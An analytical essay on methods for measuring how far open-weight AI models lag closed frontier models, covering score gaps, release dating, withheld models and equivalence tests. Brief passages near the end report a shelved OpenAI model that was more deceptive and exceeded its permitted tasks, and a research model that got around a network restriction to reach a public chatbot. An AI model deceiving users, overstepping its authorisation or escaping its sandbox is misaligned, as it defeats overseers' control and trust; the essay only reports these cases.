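The third procedure is the division from the Alder and Birch example, applied to real scores:

1. Take the best score of the follower and the best score of the frontier on the same date, and subtract.
2. Choose a period and measure how many points a year the frontier gained over it.
3. Divide the score gap by that yearly gain, and multiply by 12 to get months.

On a measure that grows exponentially, such as METR's time horizon, the analyst has to take logarithms first, which amounts to counting doublings. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used this method in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) to estimate a lag of 4.4 months. It fitted trends to METR's data and found that closed models' horizons doubled every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is therefore 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could.

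Mozilla also estimated that open models' horizons doubled every 3.9 months. At that pace, open models would take only 3.1 months to gain 0.8 of a doubling, which is the forward-looking lag. Both numbers depend on the fitted trends, and Mozilla is an advocate for open models, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026) points out. Mozilla's 4.4 months is close to Epoch's four, but that agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Epoch's figure would be six without the 5% rule.

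### Kimi K2.6 by all three procedures

Kimi K2.6 scores 151.60 in the table that Epoch AI published with its May estimate. These are the closed models around it and above it, in the order in which they took the lead:

| Closed model | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.19 |
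| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 156.63 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.73 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.35 |

The threshold clock starts at the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model to score above Kimi's 151.60. Kimi was released 153 days later, a lag of 5.0 months. Some analysts count instead from the last closed model that the follower beats, here GPT-5 Pro, which makes the lag 195 days, or 6.4 months. The two answers differ because Kimi's score lies between those of the two American models, which are more than three points apart, and the analyst has to choose which release to count from. A straight line drawn between the two releases reaches 151.60 on about 25 October, which puts Kimi 5.8 months behind.

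The day-by-day comparison gives nearly the same answer as the clock if it uses only the best-estimate scores. The last day on which no closed model scored above 151.60 was 17 November 2025, 154 days before Kimi's release. Epoch's 5% rule might shorten this gap, but applying it requires the bootstrap samples, and the table has only a score and an interval for each model.

The slope method divides the score gap by the frontier's yearly gain. The leader on 20 April was GPT-5.4 Pro, so the gap was 6.13 points. From OpenAI's o1, which scored 142.83 in December 2024, the frontier gained 14.9 points in 443 days, or 12.3 points a year, which makes the lag 6.0 months. The lag changes with the starting point. It is 4.5 months if the pace is measured from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 (16.3 points a year), and 5.5 months if measured from GPT-5 (13.4 points a year).

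Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the score gap to 7.75 points and raised the slope method's estimate from 6.0 to 7.6 months. The threshold clock's estimate stayed at 153 days because the clock had stopped when Kimi came out, and the day-by-day count grew by only those three days. Of the three procedures, only the slope method responds immediately when the leader releases a new model.

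About five to six months is a reasonable estimate of Kimi K2.6's lag on this scale. A figure given to the day would depend as much on the gaps between American release dates as on anything about Moonshot.

### How noise shortens the lag

Epoch's rule resolves uncertainty in the follower's favor. An open model needs to beat a past leader in only 5% of samples to count as level with it. Noise in the scores lets a model that is behind win some samples, and the noisier the scores, the further behind it can be and still reach 5%.

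If errors follow a bell curve, the follower counts as level with any leader scoring up to 1.645 *standard errors* above it, where the standard error is the typical error in the difference between the two models' scores. With a standard error of 2 points, Kimi K2.6 would be level with every model scoring up to 154.9, including GPT-5.2 Pro. The table below shows the results for several standard errors. The last column uses the opposite rule, which counts Kimi as level only with models it clearly beats.

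| Standard error of the difference | Lag unless clearly worse | Lag unless clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5.0 months | 5.0 months |
| 1 point | 5.0 months | 8.4 months |
| 2 points | 2.4 months | 8.4 months |
| 3 points | 2.0 months | 12.1 months |
| 4 points | none | 12.8 months |

The standard errors are assumptions, because the table of scores doesn't include the real ones for pairs of models. But in general, with enough noise, a rule of the first kind puts the follower level with the frontier and a rule of the second kind puts it a year behind.

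Much of the error in ECI scores seems to be shared, since the intervals for Kimi K2.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all reach 7.7 to 7.9 points above the models' scores. The pairing matters because when a sample raises all three scores together, the increase cancels out in the comparison. An analyst who treated the published intervals as independent would get a standard error of about 4.5 points and would declare Kimi K2.6 level with the frontier on its release day.

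Take Llama 3.1 405B as an example of the rule. It scored 128.05 in the October 2025 edition, and GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released 71 days before Llama, scored 128.42, so the lag by the best-estimate scores was 71 days. Raschka, who makes no allowance for error, also gets 71 days. Epoch AI rated Llama on par with the best closed model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130.00, so by that rating the gap had closed completely.

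Epoch's rule is reasonable because a follower that has drawn level will still score slightly lower about half the time, and would then count as behind under a strict comparison. But failing to find a difference between two models isn't evidence that they are equal. A model with few benchmark results has a noisier score, so the rule places it closer to the frontier because people have tested it less. Small developers' models are the most likely to have few results.

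The 5% rule also explains why Epoch's average gap of 8 points and average lag of four months imply a frontier that gains 24 points a year, about twice the pace in the table. The rule shortens the lag but doesn't change the score gap, so dividing one average by the other doesn't give the frontier's pace. Mozilla's chart of the ECI for 1 September 2026 shows a gap of five points, which would be two and a half months at 24 points a year but is nearly five months at 12.3.

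It is best to publish the lag under both rules, as Epoch did with its figures of four and six months. Which figure to act on depends on which mistake would do more harm. Someone preparing for downloadable models to gain a dangerous skill should worry more about overestimating the lag and can use the lower figure, while someone checking a developer's claim that it has caught up should use the higher one. Epoch warns that both figures may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

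### Lucky first crossings

A model that sets a record is usually good and also somewhat lucky. If ten models of the same true ability take a test, the top score goes to the luckiest one and overstates its ability. All three procedures rely on record scores, so their results all include some of this luck.

Testers often run more closed models than open ones, and chance tends to raise the best score more when more models are tested. The errors in the best closed and best open scores then don't fully cancel when the lag is calculated. If testers run ten closed models and three open ones, and every score has a standard error of 2 points, the best closed score will on average be 3.1 points too high and the best open score 1.7 points too high. This makes the score gap 1.4 points too wide, which adds about six weeks to the lag at 12.3 points a year.

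The bootstrap doesn't remove this bias. It resamples the existing results, so a score that was high by luck stays high in most samples. Retesting the record-setting models, ideally on new questions, and keeping only the second result would help.

Near the bottom of a scale, the problem can be bad enough to need a manual correction. The index that yaroslavvb used consists of tests that are hard for today's models, so models from 2023 and early 2024 all score close to the floor, and their order is partly due to chance. The index ranked a small model called Solar Mini as the best open model of early 2024, above Mixtral 8×7B, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-72B. Because yaroslavvb considers all three of those models stronger, he removed Solar Mini.

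Revisions to an index can similarly shift the date of a crossing. In the edition behind Epoch AI's comparison of China with the United States, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 2.2 points below OpenAI's o3, more than the one-point rule allows. In the May 2026 edition it scored 0.8 points below, so under that rule it closed the gap on 1 December 2025, eight weeks before Kimi K2.5 closed it by a strict comparison.

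### The sawtooth

The lag drops on the day an open developer releases a record-setting model. It then grows by one day per day until the next record, which gives the chart a sawtooth shape.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, Raschka had it 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed and the closed model it had matched was still Claude Fable 5.1. Amazon Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, went from 175 days to 177 in the same way. On 3 December, the best American open model was about three months behind the best Chinese one, but a month earlier Ergo hadn't been released and the comparison would have used a weaker American model.

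Epoch's table for spring 2026 shows larger swings in the lag. Kimi K2.5 came out in January, 173 days after GPT-5, the first closed model with a higher score. No open model in the table passed GPT-5 until Kimi K2.6, so by 19 April the lag by best-estimate scores had reached 255 days, or more than eight months. Kimi K2.6 came out the next day and cut the lag to 153 days, or about five months.

Lags measured at release, like those in Raschka's table and yaroslavvb's chart, are low points, because the lag then grows until the developer's next record. Kimi K2.5 was 5.7 months behind at release but 7.0 months behind on average over the 83 days until K2.6 arrived. If an open developer sets a record every three months, its average lag over all days will be about six weeks longer than its lag at release. The lag at release is better for describing a model and the average for describing a period,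 but comparing one analyst's lag at release with another's average can make the follower appear to speed up or slow down when it hasn't.

The score gap also moves in jumps, rising when a leader releases a better model and falling when a follower does, but it doesn't drift upward between releases. On 3 December it was 31 points on Raschka's index, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337.

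### When the frontier speeds up

A follower's lag can shrink even as its score gap grows. The slope method shows how, since it divides the gap by the frontier's pace. If a follower is 5 points behind a frontier that gains 10 points a year, it lags by six months. If it falls to 8 points behind while the frontier's pace doubles to 20 points a year, it lags by less than five months.

DeepSeek went through something like this in 2024. In the October 2025 edition, DeepSeek-V2 has 125 points, and Epoch AI counts it as catching up with GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release. The best closed models in mid-May 2024 were only about three points ahead of it. In late December, DeepSeek released V3, with 132.3 points. The first closed models above that level, o1-preview and o1-mini, had come out in September, so the lag had fallen to three and a half months. But OpenAI had just released o1, with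 140.6 points, so the score gap had more than doubled to about eight points.

Both changes are real, so whether they count as catching up depends on what a company needs. A company that wants last autumn's closed model at a lower price now waits less time for it, but one that competes with OpenAI for customers who will pay for the best model is in a worse position than before. In July 2026, thezvi described Kimi K3 as fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now".

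Anyone reporting a lag in months should therefore also report the score gap and the frontier's pace over the same period, so that readers can tell whether the follower or the leader sped up.

### When the frontier stands still

The opposite happens when the leader slows down. GPT-4 scores 126.0 in Epoch's May 2026 table, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later, scores 130.0. At that pace, one ECI point equaled almost four months of lag. Over the following 20 months the frontier moved five times as fast, and a point equaled about three weeks. China's maximum lag of 14 months dates from the slow period. It mostly reflects how long the frontier stayed near GPT-4's level, and is weak evidence of how much worse the Chinese models of early 2024 were.

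If the frontier stops completely, the three procedures disagree, and a tiny change in score can move the answer by months. Go back to Alder and Birch, and suppose Alder releases its 120-point model in January 2026 and then nothing more. Birch releases a model in October. The table takes the scores as exact, treats ties as level in the day-by-day comparison, and measures Alder's slope from July 2025:

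| Birch's score | Threshold clock | Day by day | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 | 9 months | 9 months | 1.5 months |
| 120 | 9 months | none | none |
| 121 | none, Birch leads | none | Birch leads |

At 119 points, Birch is one point below a nine-month-old model, and two of the procedures put it nine months behind. One more point would reduce the day-by-day lag to zero. The threshold clock would still give nine months, because it counts from the date a developer first reached that score, even though nobody has scored higher since.

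The slope column looks the most sensible only because the slope includes the last half of 2025, when Alder was still improving. Alder's slope from January onwards is zero, so the score gap can't be divided by it. During a plateau, it is better to report the score gap without converting it to months.

### Why a falling lag doesn't reach zero on schedule

A chart circulating in mid-2026 showed the open-weight lag shrinking since the summer of 2024. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended the chart's trend line to zero lag to get the date in his title, though he didn't mean it as a serious prediction. He then repeated the analysis on all 18 measures that Artificial Analysis made available to him and found that the average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months, over the whole period. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months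 to one or two, but it had grown moderately on most of the other tests.

On that date, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by Raschka's count. Raschka and Dborin used different indexes from the same testers.

Other people make the same extrapolation seriously. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* covers a study by the British AI Security Institute, which put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind in July 2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. A technology executive told NDTV that the gap had gone from ten months to four and that "soon there won't be a gap at all". This compares the top of the old range with the bottom of the new one. The midpoint fell less, from eight months to five and a half.

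Choosing better numbers doesn't rescue the method, because a lag can fall steadily without heading for zero. Take a follower that stays exactly 8 points behind while the frontier's pace doubles every year:

| Year | Frontier's pace | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points a year | 8 points | 9.6 months |
| 2 | 20 points a year | 8 points | 4.8 months |
| 3 | 40 points a year | 8 points | 2.4 months |
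| 4 | 80 points a year | 8 points | 1.2 months |

A straight line through the lags for the first two years reaches zero in year 3, even though the follower hasn't gained any points on the leader. The true lag that year is 2.4 months, and it never reaches zero, because 8 divided by a larger number is still above zero.

These charts also contain less data than they appear to. The hundreds of values in a daily series all come from a handful of releases joined by sloping lines. A line drawn from the top of one tooth to the bottom of another will fall whatever the underlying trend is. One that began in December 2024, when yaroslavvb's lag was near ten months, was almost bound to go down.

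A forecast of parity should come from extending the two score trends separately to see whether they meet. In Mozilla's fits for time horizons, open models start 0.8 of a doubling behind closed ones in September 2026, but their horizons double every 3.9 months instead of every 5.5. If both trends held, open models would catch up about 11 months later, in August 2027. If the open doubling time were 4.5 months, they would catch up in the spring of 2028, and if it were 5.5, they never would. A difference of a few weeks in the fitted doubling time therefore determines when, or whether, open models catch up. Even a good fit can't show that a developer will keep its pace once it has nobody ahead to follow.

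## Dating releases and allowing for unreleased models

A lag in months is the difference between two dates, and every model has several possible dates. An analyst who uses an early date for one model and a late date for the other can add or remove months from the lag, even if the scores stay the same.

### The dates a model can have

| Date | What happens | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | the model first has the abilities a test would measure | How fast do developers improve? |
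| Announcement | the developer publishes claims about the model | When did rivals learn what was possible? |
| Restricted preview | chosen customers or testers can use it | When did a few organisations get the skill? |
| General access | anyone can use it through the owner's service | When could customers buy it? |
| Weights published | anyone can download it | When did it become impossible to withdraw? |
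| First independent score | outsiders publish a test result | When could others check the claims? |

Testing can come before or after a model's release. Some of the GPT-5.5 results in Epoch AI's table are labelled "pre-release", so somebody evidently tested that model before the public could use it. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out with open weights on 24 April 2026, but the same table, which runs to late May, still has no ECI score for it.

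OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Kimi K2.5, which caught up with o3 on Epoch AI's scale, came out on 27 January 2026. The gap was therefore 286 days (9.4 months) measured from o3's release, or 403 days (13.2 months) measured from its announcement. The scores don't show which figure is right, because Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April. If OpenAI kept improving o3 between the announcement and the release, the December model was weaker and 13.2 months is too long.

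Epoch AI lists both of o3's dates, in separate columns for publication and version release, but the gap between the two columns isn't always a delay, because the publication date seems to be that of a model's first version. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scores 129.4, is listed with a publication date of 13 May 2024. Using that date would credit OpenAI with the score six months too early.

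Moonshot opened the Kimi K3 service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights 11 days later, on 27 July. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) confirms that the weights were published. Raschka's lag of 95 days uses the later date, and the earlier one would give 84 days. The difference hardly affects an average, but the boldest claims came between the two dates. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* appeared before anyone outside Moonshot could download the model or test it on their own servers.

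It is usually best to use the same kind of date for both developers. One exception is when estimating how soon people will be able to download a model with a capability that only closed models now offer. The lag should then be measured from the date the closed model becomes available to the date the open model's weights are released.

### The holding-time correction

Even matching release dates don't show when each developer reached a score. The *holding time* of a model is the time between the day it could first have achieved its score and the day its developer released it. For two models with the same score:

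- frontier's release date = frontier's finishing date + frontier's holding time
- follower's release date = follower's finishing date + follower's holding time

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the release lag. It equals the time between the two finishing dates, which is the *development lag*, plus the follower's holding time minus the frontier's. Rearranged:

- development lag = release lag + frontier's holding time − follower's holding time

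Suppose Alder finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 April. Birch finishes an equally good model in mid-July and releases it on 1 August. Birch's release lag is four months. Adding Alder's three-month holding time and subtracting Birch's half-month holding time gives a development lag of 4 + 3 − 0.5 = 6.5 months, the time from 1 January to mid-July.

The frontier's holding time in this formula is the holding time of the model the follower has matched, which may be quite different from that of the leader's newest model.

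Developers seldom publish the day they finished a model, so the delay before release usually has to be estimated with bounds. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch, so the delay was at least six weeks if that version was already as capable as the launched one. For o3, the minimum is 117 days under the same assumption. Training data can give an upper bound, because a model can't be complete before its latest training data exists. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a blog roundup based on the developers' own pages, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a release date of 9 November and a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so Anthropic held the finished model for little more than five months at most. The real figure is probably much lower, since the later stages of training also had to fit into those months.

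There is even less evidence about how long followers hold their models before release. Suppose the frontier developer holds a model for between 1.4 months (Mythos Preview) and 3.8 months (o3), and the follower for between zero and one month. A release lag of four months then becomes a development lag of 4.4 to 7.8 months. The correction adds 0.4 to 3.8 months, a range nearly as wide as the release lag itself. scaling01's guess of one extra month is near the low end of that range. Because the correction is so uncertain, an analyst should publish the release lag first and show the correction separately, with its range.

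### How withholding and pausing can look like catch-up

In the original example, Alder released a 120-point model in January 2026 and a 135-point model in October, when Birch reached 120. Suppose that Alder releases nothing after January. Outsiders then can't tell from the scores whether it has stopped training or has trained the 135-point model and kept it:

| What Alder does after January | Public score gap in October | True score gap in October |
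|---|---|---|
| Releases the 135-point model | 15 points | 15 points |
| Trains it but keeps it in-house | 0 points | 15 points |
| Stops training | 0 points | 0 points |

If Alder has stopped improving its models, Birch has caught up. But if Alder has a better model that it hasn't released, Birch has only matched an older one, and the gap will reappear when Alder releases the better model. The table gives the gap in points rather than months because the methods for calculating months give different results when the public frontier isn't advancing.

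Alder's unreleased model changes the score gap and the forward-looking lag, but it affects the backward-looking lag only once Birch scores above 120. If Birch releases a 125-point model in December, Birch will appear to lead based on public releases, although Alder had already passed 125 privately, months earlier.

This distinction also affects the argument about slowing down. If American companies slow their training, followers can narrow the actual gap, but if the companies keep training and only release less, just the measured gap narrows. Withholding models may also slow followers down, because they can't train on the answers of a model they can't use.

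### Withheld and suspended models in 2026

Anthropic launched Mythos Preview with restricted access on 7 April 2026. According to Axios, its flagship for general users came from the weaker Opus series until Fable 5 arrived in June. A frontier limited to models that anyone can buy therefore excludes Mythos Preview, while one that includes restricted previews counts it from its launch. In scaling01's forecast, Chinese models take 11 months to match Mythos Preview. That would rise to more than 12 months if the count started on 24 February, when Anthropic's staff had the model.

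Analysts can sometimes measure a restricted model's abilities by testing a public one. TecAdmin describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, as the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, but only verified organisations can use Mythos, which has fewer cyber security and biology safeguards. For most skills, an analyst can test Fable and use its release date for both. But on a cyber test, Fable's safeguards may block a task that the underlying model could do, making the frontier in that field look lower than it is.

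Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* describes how the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, after its release, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day. Fable 5 was nine points ahead of GLM-5.2 on the index that yaroslavvb used, so dropping it from the comparison would have narrowed the gap without any progress at Z.ai. Leaving it out made sense for a customer choosing a model that week, but it still belonged to the frontier for anyone measuring what developers could do, because Anthropic could still build such a model.

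OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to the Alder example. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so its customers waited roughly two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for a new flagship, depending on the intended October date. If GPT-6.2 is at least as capable as GPT-6.1, the shelving shortened a follower's measured lag by at most the length of that wait, and by less if another American company had already released a model as good as GPT-6.1.

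More recent reports suggest a larger gap between released and unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian account of Mills's article, employees said that Anthropic's and OpenAI's next models surpass every released system in mathematics, science and AI research but are harder to control. Some might never be released. The companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models internal or stop training more advanced ones, but had not announced either as a general policy.

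Employees' descriptions don't come with scores, so they can't be converted into months. Occasionally a withheld model produces a result that outsiders can check. Exame also reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, with help from a research version of Claude. The communities around Lean, a program that checks proofs, and its library Mathlib said they had verified it. This is better evidence of an unreleased ability than an anonymous remark, but it concerns one problem, a human mathematician took part, and it doesn't show how long Anthropic had had the model.

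### Paused training

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 stopped work on its most capable models, so in principle it let followers narrow the real gap. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra involved different models. On 20 September, a research model in training, which OpenAI had meant to work offline, got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models.

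The pause lasted 11 days by OpenAI's own count, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, on 1 October. But it had disclosed the incident on 25 September and announced the resumption only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Dating the pause by these announcements would have made it appear to last four weeks.

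Eleven days is about a third of a month, much less than the uncertainty in any of the lag estimates. Any effect will also show up late, because a pause in training delays later models and doesn't change today's scores. Anthropic told Axios that it had postponed a stage of pre-training (in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) to strengthen security. Nobody can work out how this affected its lead without knowing how long the delay was.

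### When followers choose to release

A follower with a finished model can also choose to publish it just before the leader's next release, when the score gap is smallest. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out three days before GPT-5.5 Pro widened the gap, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, five days before Fable 5.2.

However, a release shortly before a record is weak evidence that the developer planned the timing. Closed models set four ECI records between 1 January and 23 April 2026. A follower that picked a release day at random from that period would have had almost a one in five chance of landing within the five days before a record. DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April, the day after GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which was about the worst time for its comparison with closed models.

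The timing of GLM-5.2's release is more suspicious. Z.ai released it on a Saturday, one day after the order against Fable 5, and its co-founder Tang Jie criticised "external blockades" and praised openness. Z.ai could not have trained a model in a day, but it could have decided to release one that was ready. The Hindustan Times report doesn't establish that Z.ai moved the date. The timing mattered more for publicity than for Z.ai's measured lag, which may have changed by only a few days if the date did move.

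The clearest way to remove this effect is to compare developers on dates that neither of them chose, such as the first of every month. Otherwise a run of releases can look like a reversal. In July, Axios wrote that America's commanding lead was gone, while noting that GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 were still in development. In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships within ten days. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* then reported scores of 65 for Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and warned of a gap of up to nine months. Part of that swing came from changes to the index, and Chinese developers do face real pressures, but the American companies had been training their new models while their lead was supposedly gone.

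A release can be late because the model is unfinished, rather than because the developer is holding it back. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times and based on unnamed sources. The company had hoped to finish training by the end of the year, and the launch could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Because problems with chips and training data have left the model unfinished, the delay adds to Z.ai's development lag, and there is no holding time to subtract. Z.ai did release GLM-5.4, built on an existing smaller model, in November, so an analyst looking only at a list of releases would miss the delay.

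The Business Times also reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power. Kimi K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027. Because of the sawtooth pattern, doubling the interval would raise the average lag by about three months, even if each new model came out as far behind the frontier as the last. Smaller updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would reduce this increase.

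### Attempts that nobody publishes

The measurable lags for small groups come from those that succeeded. When a university lab spends its grant on a training run that fails, there is usually no model whose release can be dated, and often no paper. Missed deadlines at a company like Z.ai are easier to track because Reuters reports them.

Suppose ten small groups try to match a frontier model. Two succeed a year after its release and publish their models, and the other eight give up. The average lag of the published models is 12 months, but most of the groups never caught up. The eight failures have no catch-up date to average, so including them changes the finding to "two in ten groups matched the model within a year", which is more useful to another group deciding whether to try.

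The number of attempts also matters. If a hundred groups each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99%. The higher figure is relevant to someone worried that at least one small group could build a dangerous model, while the 5% is relevant to a particular group planning its budget. A single impressive release from a small team is consistent with both figures and doesn't show how many other teams failed.

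To estimate the success rate, an analyst has to choose the groups before knowing how they did. One way is to take every team that received computing time from a particular grant programme and check a year later which had reached a given score. The analyst also has to account for how long small groups wait between finishing a model and releasing it, because a lab that keeps its model private until a journal accepts the paper will look slower than it is.

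### When an unreleased model shouldn't count

A withheld model may not be finished. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI will keep the base of GPT-6.1 Astra and train it further with reinforcement learning for later GPT-6 models. If so, OpenAI will spend part of the time between GPT-6.1's first tests and its successor's release on development. Counting all of that time as a delay in releasing a finished model would overstate OpenAI's lead.

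Whether GPT-6.1 was finished also depends on the purpose for which it is being judged. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. Those are missing capabilities for a company that wants to hand work over to a model. But exceeding its instructions doesn't make a model less capable in an attack, so an assessment of attack capabilities that left out GPT-6.1 would understate the frontier.

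A developer may also withhold a model because each answer costs too much to produce. Such a model can set records in a laboratory, but it is weak evidence of a commercial lead because customers couldn't afford to use it. Cost doesn't seem to explain Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos 5.2, which TecAdmin lists at the same price as Fable 5.2. A model too expensive for millions of customers can still be worth running for a few research projects inside the company, where it may help to build the next one.

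Followers have unreleased models too. Z.ai plans for GLM-5.5 to have about three trillion parameters, four times as many as the model underneath GLM-5.4. A comparison that counts OpenAI's unreleased models but only Z.ai's released ones will exaggerate OpenAI's lead. If analysts count unreleased models at all, they should do so for both developers and include only models that have finished training and have scores.

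## Testing a claim to match a frontier model

Developers often announce that a new model matches one of the best closed models. If the claim is true, the developer's backward-looking lag is at most the time since that closed model came out. But the only scores available on launch day are usually the developer's own, and "matches" can mean several things.

### Equal on one test, on average, or on everything

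The weakest claim is that a model equals a frontier model on one test. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, programmers voting blind on Arena preferred its front-end code (code for the part of a website that users see) to that of every leading American model. A developer can also claim that its model is equal on average. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reports that Artificial Analysis gave K3 57 points on its Intelligence Index and Claude Opus 4.8 56. The strongest claim is that the model does about as well on every kind of task. K3 didn't meet that standard, because scaling01 found it behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old, on a set of very hard maths problems called FrontierMath.

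A company that builds websites needs only the first kind of equality, but one that wants to replace a closed model everywhere needs the third, which is much harder to show.

Claims also tend to get broader as other people repeat them. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes an experiment that gave each model up to 24 hours to speed up four programs for graphics chips. K3 was competitive with Claude Fable 5 on these tasks and substantially outperformed Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) applies the same words to the models in general, although K3 trails both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, according to Moonshot's own post.

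### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal

Suppose one model can solve 80% of all tasks of some kind and another can solve 70%. A tester gives each model 50 tasks. The standard error of the difference is 8.6 points, so the tester will find a significant difference at the usual 5% level only about one time in five. The rest of the time, the tester will report no significant difference, even though the second model fails 50% more often than the first. With 500 tasks each, the tester would detect the difference 96% of the time.

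A significance test assumes that the models are equal and measures the evidence against that assumption. A small set of questions provides little evidence either way, so the easiest way to make the models appear equal is to ask few questions.

An *equivalence test* puts the burden of proof on the claim of parity. Drug regulators use the same idea to decide whether a generic medicine works like the original. For two models, it goes like this:

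1. Before seeing any results, choose a *margin*, the largest deficit that wouldn't matter for the purpose.
2. Test both models and subtract the leader's score from the follower's.
3. Work out the 90% interval, which is the difference plus or minus 1.645 standard errors.
4. Call the models equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero.

Only the lower end of the interval matters for a claim to match the frontier, because a follower that turns out better still satisfies the claim. Statisticians call this one-sided test a *non-inferiority test*. A follower whose true deficit equals the margin has a 5% chance of passing.

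CAISI's July results for GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 show how the two tests differ. The table uses a margin of five percentage points and treats CAISI's published error margins as standard errors, which they appear to be.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 minus Opus 4.8 | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Matches within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | +0.5 | −4.2 to +5.2 | no | yes |
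| FrontierScience (science) | −5.0 | −12.0 to +2.0 | no | undecided |
| SWE-bench Verified (code) | −11.8 | −15.9 to −7.7 | yes | no |
| PortBench (code) | −19.0 | −28.9 to −9.1 | yes | no |

A significance test would treat the first two benchmarks alike. The equivalence test distinguishes them, because the data are consistent with GLM-5.2 being 12 points worse on FrontierScience. If the margin were three points instead of five, the result on GPQA Diamond would also be inconclusive, so the tester should set the margin before seeing the scores.

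Proving parity takes a lot of questions. If the two models really are equal, the number needed for an 80% chance of passing is roughly:

- questions = 6.2 × share of questions on which the models disagree ÷ margin²

If two models each answer 75% of questions correctly and their successes are unrelated, they disagree on 37.5% of questions. With a margin of five points (0.05), the tester then needs about 930 questions. In practice, models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so they disagree less often. If they disagree on only 15% and the tester compares them question by question, about 370 questions are enough. CAISI's table gives each model's error separately, so the intervals above are probably somewhat wider than those from a question-by-question comparison.

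Proving that two models are equal in every area is harder still. If two equal models have an 80% chance of passing each of nine independent tests of equality, they have only a 13% chance of passing all nine. A tester who requires parity in every area therefore needs much larger tests, or has to accept "undecided" as the result of some of them.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is the best-known case of an independent tester contradicting a developer. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own data indicated that the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both roughly two months old at the time. In CAISI's tests, it performed at a similar level to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

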